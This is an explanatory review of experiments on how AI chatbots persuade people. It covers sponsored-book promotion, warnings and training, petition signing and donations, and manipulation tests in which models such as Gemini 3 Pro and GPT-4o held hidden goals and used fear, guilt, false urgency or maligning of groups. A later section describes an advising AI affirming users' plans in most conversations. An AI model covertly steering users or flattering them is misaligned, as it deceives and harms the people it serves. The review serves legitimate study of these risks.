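The active promotion had a much larger effect than the chatbot format. More than half of the shoppers still chose a sponsored book, even though they had been warned that the chatbot would promote some books and every sponsored book was labeled. The warning lowered that share by an estimated 5.7 points, which could be chance. The published standard errors give a 95% range from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 1, so the warning may have helped moderately, but it did not remove most of the chatbot's influence. The groups with and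 without the warning were also in separate studies, run in January and February 2026.

The chatbots told to hide their intent were less persuasive than those that promoted books openly because they promoted the sponsored books less forcefully. For example, they gave other books dull descriptions much less often. Differences in the persuasive tactics and language that Salvi and colleagues measured could account for over 90% of the gap. Shoppers who used the secretive chatbots don't seem to have been warier, since they detected less promotion than shoppers who used the openly promoting ones. Shoppers still chose sponsored books about 14 points more often with the secretive chatbots than with a chatbot that only listed those books first.

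### What the cash offer shows

Salvi and colleagues then offered each participant $1 instead of the chosen book. If the chatbot had pushed people into choosing books they didn't want, those people should have been more willing to take the money. Depending on the group, 30.3% to 38.7% of participants kept their book, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction, because people kept books they had been talked into about as often as books they had found through search.

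The offer also shows how little most participants valued their choice. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet more than six in ten people preferred a dollar. In a pilot study that offered $2, almost everyone took the money. Many shoppers therefore had little reason to think hard about which book to choose, so similar rates of taking the cash don't show that they thought seriously before accepting or resisting persuasion.

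Participants could change their minds after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. The share keeping their book fell by 1.2 points in the search group, which could be chance, and by about 5 points in each of the three groups with a promoting chatbot. If about 35% had initially kept the book, a 5-point fall is roughly one in seven of them. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the warning and the labels, so they seem to have learned something from the full explanation that they hadn't learned from the earlier warning.

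Salvi and colleagues suggest that the warning failed because shoppers saw the labels but didn't connect them with the chatbot's arguments. A label identifies the sponsored product, but it doesn't show that the chatbot is also criticizing the others. Another possible explanation is that shoppers had little reason to resist. Sponsorship was random, so sponsored books were as good on average as the others, and a shopper who knowingly followed the chatbot might have lost nothing except perhaps a slightly better match. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether warnings work against a persuader whose advice would do harm.

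### Warnings about political persuasion

Warnings had a clearer effect on political opinions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested two disclosures before conversations about 60 policy issues. Telling people they were about to talk to an AI made no detectable difference. Adding that the chatbot intended to persuade them, and how, reduced the average shift in attitude from about 13 points to 6.3. The reduction didn't depend on people's initial views and wasn't caused by people leaving the conversation early.

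*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) pooled all of one team's experiments on short warnings and found that the warnings reduced the persuasive effect by 48.1% (95% range 36.8% to 59.5%). The individual estimates varied no more than chance would produce, so the reduction doesn't seem to depend on one unusual topic or wording. The warning in the bookshop experiment had a smaller effect. It reduced the chatbot's influence by about 17%, from 34.4 points to 28.7, measured as the increase over a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first.

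Some of this difference may come from the outcomes the experiments measured. According to *Sensed but Not Told*, earlier research often found that disclosure changed people's opinions of AI-generated content more readily than it changed what they chose or shared. Participants can also resist more easily by moving a slider less than by searching for another book.

Demand effects may also explain why warnings reduce measured persuasion. A participant who reads that a chatbot intends to persuade people may conclude that the researchers want to see resistance. The warning could make participants less susceptible, reduce the pressure they feel to agree, or both. A disclosure that halves the measured shift may therefore have less effect on what people privately believe. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could inform a random group that the disclosure is expected to fail, or test whether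 the warning changes decisions that cost participants money.

Warnings might also have different effects outside a study. In a real campaign, people who learn that a chatbot is designed to persuade them could decline to talk to it, so a warning could protect more people than the experiments suggest. But people who see the same notice every day may stop reading it.

### Training people before they meet the persuader

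Training can teach people more about how AI systems persuade than a short notice can. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a tutorial in which participants act as a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers and choose between responses according to a reward. During these exercises, they see manipulative text, write persuasive messages about losing weight, and learn how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details.

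In the experiment, 274 people either took the tutorial or watched a video about the history of AI. Each then interacted with an AI that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money without naming a particular cause, or helped the participant book a hotel while highlighting certain options. Fan and colleagues counted the persuasion as successful if the participant agreed to pay or chose the target hotel.

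The tutorial multiplied the odds of successful persuasion by 0.58. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this isn't the same as a 42% fall in the share of people persuaded. If half of the untrained people gave in, for example, the odds would be 1 to 1. Training would reduce them to 0.58 to 1, and 37% of people would give in:

*0.58 ÷ (1 + 0.58) = 0.37*

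The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from 0.35 to 0.96. The upper end would mean almost no protection, and the lower end a fall from 50% to 26% in the same example. The experiment had only about 46 people for each combination of training and situation, so it provides little evidence about which kind of persuasion the tutorial works against.

The video is a better comparison than no activity, because it also took participants' time and taught them about AI. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, which suggests that the tutorial did more than make people generally suspicious. But only the tutorial included examples of manipulation, and someone who has just seen those examples can easily guess how the researchers hope they will respond to an AI asking for money.

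The payments are hard to interpret. Participants could choose any amount from one cent to $100, and those who agreed to pay offered an average of $43 to $72, depending on the group and the cause. Participants earned $12 an hour for the study, so those who made offers may not have thought of the money as their own.

A lower success rate also isn't always a benefit. Trained participants were less likely to agree in all three situations, including the request to help a children's charity. Among those who did agree, trained participants gave more than untrained ones to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the AI that named no cause ($43 against $61). This would fit better judgement, but Fan and colleagues don't report a clear statistical difference, and the averages leave out everyone who refused. Liu and colleagues' quiz design could test training more cleanly, because the same AI argues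 for both right and wrong answers. Useful training would make participants less likely to accept the wrong answers but still likely to accept the right ones.

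## Experiments in which agreeing costs money or effort

Someone who agrees to sign a petition or give to charity gives up money, time or personal details even if every argument they heard was true, whereas a quiz taker who trusts a persuader loses money only if the advice is wrong.

A donation is better evidence of sincere agreement than a rating, because giving money away takes more than politeness. But it is also a narrower measure, because it misses people who are persuaded but don't give. For example, someone who becomes convinced that mosquito nets save lives may still keep the money for rent.

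A simple model shows how opinions and actions can come apart. Suppose people act when:

*support for the cause + push from the conversation > cost of acting*

A conversation can raise several people's support by the same amount but change the behaviour of only some of them. Suppose support is measured from 1 to 7, people sign a petition if their support is above 6, and a conversation adds half a point. Someone who starts at 3 rises to 3.5 and doesn't sign. Someone who starts at 5.8 rises to 6.3 and signs because of the conversation. Someone who starts at 6.4 would have signed anyway.

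Demand effects can also influence the results when agreeing costs little, since a helpful participant may well think the researchers hope for a gift to charity. De Quidt and colleagues found demand effects with stakes of up to about a dollar.

### Money that arrives as a bonus

In most donation experiments, researchers supply the money that participants give away, and people treat it differently from their wages. *The Bonus-Income Donation Norm* (Drouvelis, Isen and Marx, 2019) tested this with 217 people, mostly students, at the University of Birmingham. Participants earned an average of £9.82 by solving word puzzles and multiplying numbers, and could give some of it to a local children's hospice. They then received a surprise bonus of £1 or £3 and a second chance to give.

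Participants repeated either the word task or the number task, chosen at random, so their earnings depended partly on chance. Donations rose by more than 1.5% for each extra 1% of bonus income. Extra earned income had little effect, and the researchers could rule out a rise in donations of 0.5% or more for each extra 1% earned.

A second experiment suggests that this is because people expect a much smaller share of earnings than of a bonus to go to charity. Drouvelis and colleagues asked other people how morally appropriate most people would consider various donations, and rewarded answers that matched the most common one. For someone with a £1 bonus, the smallest donation rated at least "somewhat morally appropriate" was 50p. For someone with a £3 bonus it was £1, and the standards for £13 of earnings were close to those for the £3 bonus.

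Carlsson, He and Martinsson (2013), in *Easy come, easy go*, also found that people gave more from a windfall than from money they had earned, in the laboratory and outside it. A bonus on top of a survey fee is probably closer to a windfall, so persuading someone to donate part of it may be much easier than persuading them to give up part of their pay.

The size of the sum also has a small effect. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, pooled 31 studies with 3,233 participants. In the dictator game, one person divides money with another who has no say. Higher stakes reduced the share people gave by 0.14 standard deviations on average, and by more in studies that compared sums further apart. Larney and colleagues excluded earned money because people's sense of entitlement to it could be mistaken for an effect of its size. Any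 comparison of a £1 bonus with someone's real savings also mixes the effect of size with the effect of entitlement.

### Signing real petitions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Kobi Hackenburg, Luke Hewitt and three colleagues measured political acts that take money or effort. They ran two studies in Britain, in September 2025 and March 2026, and collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. An AI talked with most participants about one of eight causes, such as proportional representation, the treatment of mother pigs or police use of facial recognition. The researchers told the AI to persuade the person to sign a real petition without revealing that aim. About a fifth of participants instead had a neutral conversation, on a subject such as recycling or antibiotics.

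After the conversation, participants could open the petition's website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation behind it, and sign. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. Participants could also direct money to that organisation or to GiveWell, a group that evaluates charities. In the first study, they could give away part of a bonus or click the screen up to 100 times, raising 3p per click.

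| Effect of the persuasive AI | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Directing charity money to the petition's sponsor | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 percentage points | not measured |
| Clicks to raise money (maximum 100) | +2.3 clicks | not measured |

The effects were smaller where agreeing required participants to give their own money or effort. Choosing which charity gets money costs the chooser nothing, and signing a petition means giving up some privacy and receiving a few emails. The persuasive conversation raised the average donation by only 8p, and the extra clicks were worth about 7p. The effect on clicking was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded a petition about child poverty. Because the outcomes use different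 units, the table doesn't show exactly how much money or effort a request must involve before persuasion stops working, but it suggests that the signature figures would overstate the AI's success with requests that require more of either.

The second study changed the models, the persuasion strategies and two of the eight causes, and recruited new people, so its larger effect on signing doesn't measure progress in AI. In the first study, the AI followed either instructions to provide information or a strategy drawn at random from 200. The second used eight strategies from research on what gets people to act, and even the least effective raised signing by 16.2 points.

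The first study also randomly assigned participants a bonus of 50p, £1, £2 or £4, making it one of the few AI persuasion experiments to vary how much money the target has at stake. The AI raised donations by 12p among people with the two larger bonuses. If the groups were of equal size, the overall average increase of 8p implies an increase of about 4p among people with the two smaller bonuses. These increases are about 4% and 5% of each group's average bonus, too close after rounding to show whether persuasion weakened as the bonus grew. Because all the bonuses were small, these results provide little evidence about sums large enough to matter to people.

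### Methods that change opinions and methods that get signatures

The researchers also asked people to rate their support for the petition before and after the conversation. They could then check whether the ways of using AI that raised support most also produced the most signatures. The first study tested 15 ways, using five models with three kinds of instructions each. The second tested eight, one for each strategy.

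The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first study and 0.18 in the second. A correlation of 1 would mean that the effects rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means no such relationship. Neither result was distinguishable from zero, but 15 and 8 are very small numbers for estimating a correlation. A standard calculation gives these 95% ranges:

| Study | Conditions compared | Correlation | 95% range |
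|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 |
| Second | 8 | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.79 |
| Both, pooled | 23 | 0.09 | −0.37 to 0.51 |

The second study alone is compatible with a strong positive correlation between ratings and signing. The pooled range makes a correlation much above 0.5 unlikely. Even a correlation of 0.5 would leave three-quarters of the variation in signing effects unexplained, so ratings would be a poor guide to signing.

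Noisy estimates pull a correlation towards zero, so the true relationship could be stronger than the table suggests. Each of the 15 conditions in the first study had only about 430 people, and in a group that size chance typically moves the signing rate by about 2 percentage points. The problem was smaller in the second study, which had about 1,000 people per strategy. A test of whether the strategies differed in their effect on signing gave a value of 22.4, while chance alone would give about 7 on average. This implies that roughly two-thirds of the variation between strategies was real.

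The effect of giving people information is better evidence that persuasion and action work differently. In the first study, telling the AI to provide facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for randomly drawn strategies, but the effects on signing were almost equal, at 12 and 13 points. In the second study, the same approach was among the best at changing ratings and the worst at getting signatures. These comparisons are between large, randomly assigned groups, so they don't depend on fitting a line through a few data points.

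Across the conditions, how much people said they had learned correlated strongly with the effect on support (0.87 in the first study and 0.85 in the second), but only weakly with the effect on signing (−0.15 and −0.16). The strong correlations show that 15 or even 8 conditions are enough to reveal a very close relationship, which makes it less likely that noise hid one between support and signing.

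Changing someone's mind may still influence what they do. The correlation compares persuasion methods, so it does not show whether individuals whose support rose were more likely to sign. They may well have been, and on average the AI increased both support and signing. However, the results undermine the practice of ranking AI systems or persuasion techniques by their effect on ratings and assuming that the same order holds for behaviour.

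The strategies that got the most signatures often focused directly on getting people to act. Asking people to plan when and how they would sign raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through increasingly specific commitments raised it by 20.6. An AI that could choose freely among all the techniques did best, raising it by 23.7. The best strategy raised signing by only 7.5 points more than the worst, while the strategies' effects on support varied more than tenfold.

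### Who changed their mind and who signed

An exploratory analysis compared people who already supported the petition (those who began above 5 on the 7-point scale) with everyone else. The effects on attitudes were concentrated among non-supporters, and the effects on behaviour among supporters. Supporters had little room to raise their ratings, but a further check indicated that this didn't cause the split.

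Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues relate this to an old distinction in politics between persuading opponents and mobilising people who already agree. It also fits the threshold model, since supporters are more likely to be just below the threshold for acting. A non-supporter can become much more sympathetic and still not care enough to give their email address.

Much of the 19.7-point effect came from people who already favoured the cause but hadn't yet acted, so it doesn't mean that the AI talked one person in five into signing something they had opposed. Mobilising supporters could still matter a great deal in politics, but it doesn't show that an AI can overcome serious resistance. A test that requires real money or effort from participants can still be easy for the AI if they already like the idea.

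### The charity contest

In the charity experiment of the 2026 contests between AI and humans, Hackenburg and colleagues gave professional fundraisers a task closer to their usual work. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers received the same pay and prizes as in the experiment on attitudes. The AI persuader, Claude Opus 4.6, was told to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, an approach that had made people more likely to sign in the petition research.

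Each participant had a text conversation with the AI, with a canvasser, or with an AI about an unrelated topic. They could then give any part of a £1 study bonus to the charity. The effects below are in percentage points of the bonus, so one point is a penny.

| Comparison | Effect on donations | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| AI against unrelated conversation | +21.3 | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Canvassers against unrelated conversation | +6.6 | 1.5 to 11.6 |
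| AI against canvassers | +14.7 | 11.3 to 18.1 |

The 14.7-point lead is more reliable than the claim that the AI was more than three times as effective. The AI's effect and the canvassers' effect were both measured against the same control group, which had only 341 people, compared with 1,528 who met the AI and 1,019 who met a canvasser. With the lead fixed at 14.7 points, the AI would be about 11 times as effective as the canvassers if their true effect were at the bottom of its range, and a little over twice as effective if it were at the top.

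As in the attitude experiments, the human persuaders' result suggests an upper limit on demand effects. If participants felt equal pressure to please the human and AI persuaders, that pressure explains at most about 6.6 of the AI's 21.3 points.

Most of the AI's lead came from larger gifts rather than from more people giving. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the average gift among those who gave was 12.9 points higher. These figures can produce a 14.7-point lead only if at least about two-thirds of the people who met a canvasser gave something. If those donors gave an average of 50p, for instance, the share would be about 85%. Most participants were evidently willing to give some of their pound.

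Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques the survey covered, with the largest gap, 15.0 points, for helping them plan what to do. These ratings don't explain the result because, as Hackenburg and colleagues warn, people who felt convinced may have given their partner high marks for everything.

AppcoUK's past donors gave an average of about £36.50 each to Save the Children, presumably from their own money. Participants in the experiment could give at most £1, from a bonus they had just received. The result supports the claim that AI can beat professional fundraisers at using a text chat to persuade people to donate from a small windfall. Hackenburg and colleagues call the donation consequential but low-stakes. The AI's effect was no longer detectable when the researchers offered the same people another £1 several months later.

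### Dividing a possible £97

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found no effect of AI on giving in a study with a much larger sum, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked them how they would split the prize with the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody.

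The analysis included 572 people, but this number includes the human advisers. The published test statistics imply that 423 people decided how to split the prize, of whom 144 had AI advice, 150 had human advice and 129 had none. They pledged these averages:

| Group | Average pledge | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Human advice | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| No advice | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

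None of the differences was statistically significant. Nobody told the advisers to increase donations, so comparing these figures with the charity contest doesn't show that AI can persuade people to give up 21p but not £20.

The AI's instructions explained the lottery, with an example in which someone keeps £50 and donates £47. The AI was also told that a user would ask for advice, and was asked to stay on topic. The human advisers received almost the same explanation. Neither the AI nor the human advisers had a goal, so the study measures what happens when people talk a decision over, not whether an AI can persuade them to give.

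The AI mostly went along with what people already wanted. It affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never challenged it outright. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it named an amount about 64% of the time, averaging £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. An AI that adapts this readily to the person it is advising is unlikely to change the average donation.

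Advice can also influence individuals without changing the average. If it has no set direction, it could lead one person to give £20 more and another to give £20 less. Maier and colleagues asked people in the advice groups for a provisional amount beforehand, and a few later raised or lowered it by more than £50. Most changed it only a little, and the provisional amounts accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation in the final ones.

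Participants found the AI more convincing, trustworthy and rational than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations or more on each measure. They also said it had changed their minds slightly more. But the split of the money did not differ, so asking people how convincing an AI was may reveal little about what it got them to do.

### Whether the lottery study could have found an effect

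Maier and colleagues report neither a power calculation nor the odds of winning. Power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size, and their published results allow a rough estimate. The AI group pledged £4.60 less than the group without advice, and the test statistic for this difference was 1.59, so its standard error is:

*£4.60 ÷ 1.59 ≈ £2.90*

The 95% range for the effect of AI advice therefore runs from about £10.30 less to £1.10 more. A true effect would have to be about £8.10 (2.8 standard errors, or 8% of the prize) to have an 80% chance of being detected.

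The sample was large enough to rule out a big increase in giving after neutral advice, but not to establish that advice makes no difference. The study would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the AI's in the charity contest (21.3% of the money), but it would have missed an effect the size of the canvassers' (6.6%) about four times in ten. In an additional analysis, the data were only 2.4 times as likely if AI advice had no effect as if it had one, which Maier and colleagues consider weak evidence of no effect.

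How much was at stake depends on the missing odds. If everyone entered a draw for a single prize, each of the 423 deciders had an expected 23p or so to divide (£97 ÷ 423). The lottery would be worth more on average than a guaranteed £1 only if the chance of winning was better than 1 in 97. A larger prize therefore doesn't necessarily mean a larger stake, though participants may have thought about the £97 and not the odds.

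People respond to the size of a prize even when they don't know their chances of winning it. In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2021) asked Spanish students what share of a lottery prize they would give to charity, without telling them the odds. The students pledged 48% of €5, 26% of €100 and 22% of €1,000. Many pledged the whole €5, but only 2% pledged the whole €1,000. The €100 group took part online during a Covid lockdown and the others in classrooms, so comparisons with the €100 group are less reliable. Still, people without advice in Maier and colleagues' study pledged 31% of £97, which fits this pattern.

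### What else differed

The sum of money is one of many differences between the two donation experiments.

| | Charity contest | £97 lottery |
|---|---|---|
| AI's task | Obtain a donation | Give advice when asked |
| Money | £1 bonus | £97 only if the person won, odds not reported |
| Charity | Save the Children | Against Malaria Foundation |
| Comparison group | Unrelated conversation with an AI | No conversation |
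| Before the conversation | Rated their willingness to donate | Named a provisional amount (advice groups only) |
| What people knew about their partner | Not told whether human or AI | Told truthfully |
| Human partners | Professional fundraisers | Other participants |
| AI model | Claude Opus 4.6 | ChatGPT-5.5 |
| People deciding | 2,888 | 423 |

Several of these differences could reduce the effect in the lottery study. Naming an amount first may have given people a figure to stick to, and knowing that the adviser was an AI may have made some people more cautious. But the AI's task is the most important difference, because if the AI isn't told which way to push people, there is no reason to expect their choices to shift in a particular direction.

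In *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, 1,949 Americans divided $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, the same charity as in the lottery. A conversation with an AI that argued for the foundation increased donations to it by 45.9% compared with a control conversation, and a fixed message increased them by 28.7%. The dollar was going to charity in any case, so agreeing cost the participants nothing. The result shows that an AI can persuade people to give more of that dollar to the foundation, but not that it can persuade them to give their own money.

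In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had participants choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better, and varied which fund a chatbot promoted. The share choosing the better fund rose by over 20 percentage points when the chatbot promoted it, and fell by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. Averaging the two effects would hide most of the chatbot's influence, just as an average over neutral advisers might.

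*Decision making following advice from humans and AI* (DePaemelere, Mollerstrom and Thunstrom, 2026), a project registered in August, may make the comparison with the lottery study easier. It concerns advice about dividing $10. In one condition, a human adviser recommends keeping $8 and giving $2.

### An experiment that would isolate the stake

Testing whether higher stakes weaken AI persuasion requires changing the sum and keeping everything else the same. A minimal version has four randomly assigned groups. Two could win £1 and two could win £100, with the same stated odds, say 1 in 100. Within each pair, one group talks to an AI with instructions to raise donations to a particular charity, and the other talks to it about something unrelated. The effect of the stake is a difference between two persuasive effects:

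*effect of stake = (persuaded − control, at £100) − (persuaded − control, at £1)*

Each sum needs its own control group because people give a smaller share of larger prizes even without persuasion. Without those controls, the fall from 48% to 22% among the Spanish students would look like growing resistance to the AI. Starting from a smaller share also leaves more room for donations to rise, so the AI's effect could be larger at £100 even though giving costs more.

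Judging from the published ranges, the share people donated in the charity contest had a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points. With that much variation, the experiment would need about 450 people per group, or 1,800 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the AI's effect from 21 points. Paying one person in a hundred would keep the expected total cost of the £100 prizes to about £900.

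Participants may find a 1-in-100 chance of winning £1 too trivial to think about, so another pair of groups should receive £1 for certain, as in the charity contest. Comparing them with those given the small chance would show how uncertainty changes the result. Researchers could also add groups who earn the money before deciding how much to keep, to test whether people are less willing to give up wages than a windfall.

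Researchers should report the results both in pounds and as a share of the money at stake. If the AI's effect fell from 21% of £1 to 10.5% of £100, it would halve as a share, but the amount the AI talked people out of would rise from 21p to £10.50 per person.

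## Manipulation tests with a hidden goal, on people and on simulated users

In a manipulation test, the AI has a goal that the participant doesn't know about, and researchers record which methods it uses and whether they work. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine such studies on the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, covering public policy, personal finance and health in each of three countries. The studies had 3,590 participants in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India.

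In the finance studies, participants thought they were testing an investment platform. They divided an imaginary sum (£1,000 in Britain) between a safe fund and a risky one, learned more about the funds, and divided the money again. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that worked fast but left some users groggy and a slower one with few side effects. In the policy studies, they rated a proposal, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with cash payments.

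Software randomly assigned participants to three groups of similar size. One group talked to a model that was told to secretly promote one option using specific manipulative techniques. Another talked to a model that also had a secret goal, but was told not to deceive people or invent facts. The third read six cards that favoured one option.

### Flips, strengthening and commitments

Participants who started on the opposite side of the midpoint from the AI's goal could "flip" by crossing the midpoint. Those who started on the AI's side, or exactly at the midpoint, could "strengthen" their belief by moving at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Someone at 60, for example, had to reach 80. A flip therefore depends partly on how close to the midpoint someone started.

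Participants then had two chances to act. They could make a commitment in principle, by signing a petition or asking to speak to a financial or health adviser. They could also commit money, by giving up part of a bonus for a campaign group or a trial of the supplement, or by staking an extra £1 or $1 on their investment strategy. The published counts give these percentages:

| Outcome | Domain | Model told to manipulate | Model with hidden goal only | Cards |
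|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped | Policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Flipped | Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Flipped | Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Strengthened | Policy | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Strengthened | Finance | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Strengthened | Health | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Commitment in principle | Policy | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Commitment in principle | Finance | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Commitment in principle | Health | 21% | 21% | 20% |
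| Money | Policy | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Money | Finance | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Money | Health | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which divide the odds of an outcome with the AI by the odds with the cards. A ratio of 1 means no difference. In the policy studies, 232 people flipped and 276 didn't after talking to the model with only a hidden goal, compared with 174 and 379 after reading the cards:

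*odds ratio = (232 ÷ 276) ÷ (174 ÷ 379) ≈ 1.83*

The share who flipped rose from 31% to 46%.

The model had its largest advantage over the cards in finance, with odds ratios above 3 for both flipping and strengthening beliefs. In policy, both versions of the model changed beliefs more than the cards did and got more people to sign petitions, but the rise in donations could be due to chance. In health, the model told to manipulate flipped more people's beliefs than the cards did (odds ratio 1.42), while the model with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs (0.73). Neither version had a detectable effect on what people did about their health choice.

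The finance commitments are hard to interpret as obedience to the AI, because participants staked the extra money on their own final strategy, which was not necessarily the one the AI favoured. The AI may have made people more confident in their choice or more interested in the task.

### How a persuasive baseline lowers the score

On the odds ratios alone, the model seems to have been far better at strengthening beliefs in finance than in health. Yet the version told to manipulate strengthened the beliefs of 59% of eligible people in health and only 49% in finance. The odds ratios differ because the health cards strengthened 58% and the finance cards 17%. Comparing the health model with each set of cards shows how much this matters:

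*against the health cards: (333 ÷ 234) ÷ (315 ÷ 231) ≈ 1.04*

*against the finance cards: (333 ÷ 234) ÷ (99 ÷ 489) ≈ 7.0*

The second figure is only an illustration, because the finance cards concern a different subject.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the presentation of the health cards made them more appealing. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group, while the finance cards looked like analysts' opinions and the policy cards like summaries of search results. The tasks may also have differed in difficulty, since people may move a preference slider more readily than they move half of their remaining money into one fund, whatever they have just read. A fourth group that received no one-sided information would show how much of the difference came from the cards.

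The conversations were also worse in health than in policy. On a five-point scale, participants rated the model with only a hidden goal 2.8 for knowledge in health and 4.3 in policy, and they found it more repetitive in health. The researchers think safety training on medical subjects may have made the model stick closely to the information in its instructions.

### Stakes that people believed in

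The funds, supplements and campaign groups were all invented, and participants learned this only at the end. The researchers still call the design incentive-compatible, which is defensible for the money decisions. A participant who believes that choosing to give up 40% of a bonus will actually reduce it by 40% has a reason to answer honestly, even if no charity exists.

The argument depends on participants believing the story. A quiz checked that they understood the investment payouts, but someone could pass it while suspecting that no investment would take place. In the policy studies, participants had to stay in the study's browser window so that they couldn't look up the non-existent groups. This protected the deception but also removed a defence people have against real manipulation.

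The stakes didn't apply to the belief measures. Participants divided the £1,000 knowing that it was imaginary, and learned about the extra £1 only after they had fixed their strategy. That £1 would become £2 if the strategy gained more than 5%, fall to 50p if it lost more than 5%, and otherwise stay the same:

*average gain from staking £1 = chance of growth × £1 − chance of decline × £0.50*

Staking the money therefore made money on average unless a decline was more than twice as likely as growth. These generous terms may be why over half of the people who read cards staked the money. A participant who staked the £1 after talking to the AI wasn't necessarily acting against their own interests.

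The same problem limits what the studies can show about harm. The AI promoted the safe fund to some people and the risky fund to others, and neither was a wrong choice. Akbulut and colleagues say that causing real harm to participants would be indefensible, so they substitute small apparent losses. The results show that an AI with a secret goal can influence choices people think are real, but not how people respond when following its advice would clearly hurt them.

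### Manipulative cues and their results

The researchers measured propensity, or how often the model attempts manipulation, by having a language model check every reply in the policy studies for eight manipulative cues. These include appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency, and blaming or maligning a group of people. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model given a hidden goal but not told to manipulate.

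The model told to manipulate gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the other version, but none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two. The flip rate was about 3 points higher with the model told to manipulate, with a rough 95% range from 3 points lower to 10 points higher, so the data don't rule out a moderate benefit from manipulation.

Across the three domains, only three of the 12 comparisons between the two versions were significant. The largest difference was in health, where telling the model to manipulate raised the flip rate from 41% to 55%. Nobody counted cues in the health conversations, so the reason for this increase is unclear. Manipulative language may have been more effective on health, or the instructions may have made the model more engaging in other ways.

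People were less likely to move in the AI's direction when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group or encouraged doubt about other people and institutions. These correlations don't show which cues work. For example, the AI might appeal to fear only after milder arguments have failed, and so mostly with resistant people.

The cue counts are also uncertain. The language model that did the counting agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples, but matched human judgements on only 57% of a harder set. Experts and ordinary participants also disagreed with each other about the hard cases. The difference between 30.3% and 8.8% is large enough to be convincing, but the exact rates depend on how one distinguishes an appeal to fear from a fair warning.

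### Differences between countries

Results from India differed significantly from British or American results in 22 of 24 comparisons. Britain and the United States were more alike, with no significant difference in seven of the 12 comparisons in the published table. (The text of the paper gives nine of 14, but four outcomes in three domains make only 12.)

Those tests don't show that the AI was more or less manipulative in India, because they combine the people who talked to the AI with those who read cards. Suppose that 40% of card readers and 50% of AI users sign a petition in one country, and 20% and 30% do in another. The countries differ greatly in how often people sign, but the AI adds 10 points in both. A test of whether the AI's effect varies would compare the gap between AI and cards in each country:

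*difference in effect = (AI − cards in India) − (AI − cards in Britain)*

Indian participants made more commitments in the policy and health studies even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. They may have been more willing to sign and pay in general, or more inclined to agree to a researcher's requests. The policies and bonuses also differed between countries. For these reasons, it makes sense to test a system where people will use it, but it remains unclear whether people in any of the countries are more susceptible to AI.

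### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

In the DeepMind studies, the researchers set the topics. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied conversations closer to the way people use chatbots. They call their framework and dataset PUPPET. Their 1,035 British and American participants chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns.

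Some participants used a version of the model with a harmful hidden incentive, such as making users depend on it or spend more money. Others used a version whose hidden incentive was meant to be beneficial, such as encouraging users to be independent or choose cheaper options, or a version with no hidden incentive. The researchers also varied whether the model received information about the participant.

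Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement (for example, that working too hard can improve people's lives) from 0 to 100. Ratings rose by 3.3 points on average, but the changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points. The average is a poor measure of GPT-4o's influence because harmful incentives would often push people towards a statement and beneficial ones would push them away from it.

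Shen and colleagues then used GPT-4o to score the transcripts with methods from earlier research on detecting manipulation and deception. Eight of the nine scores had almost no relationship with how far beliefs moved. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated only weakly (0.14).

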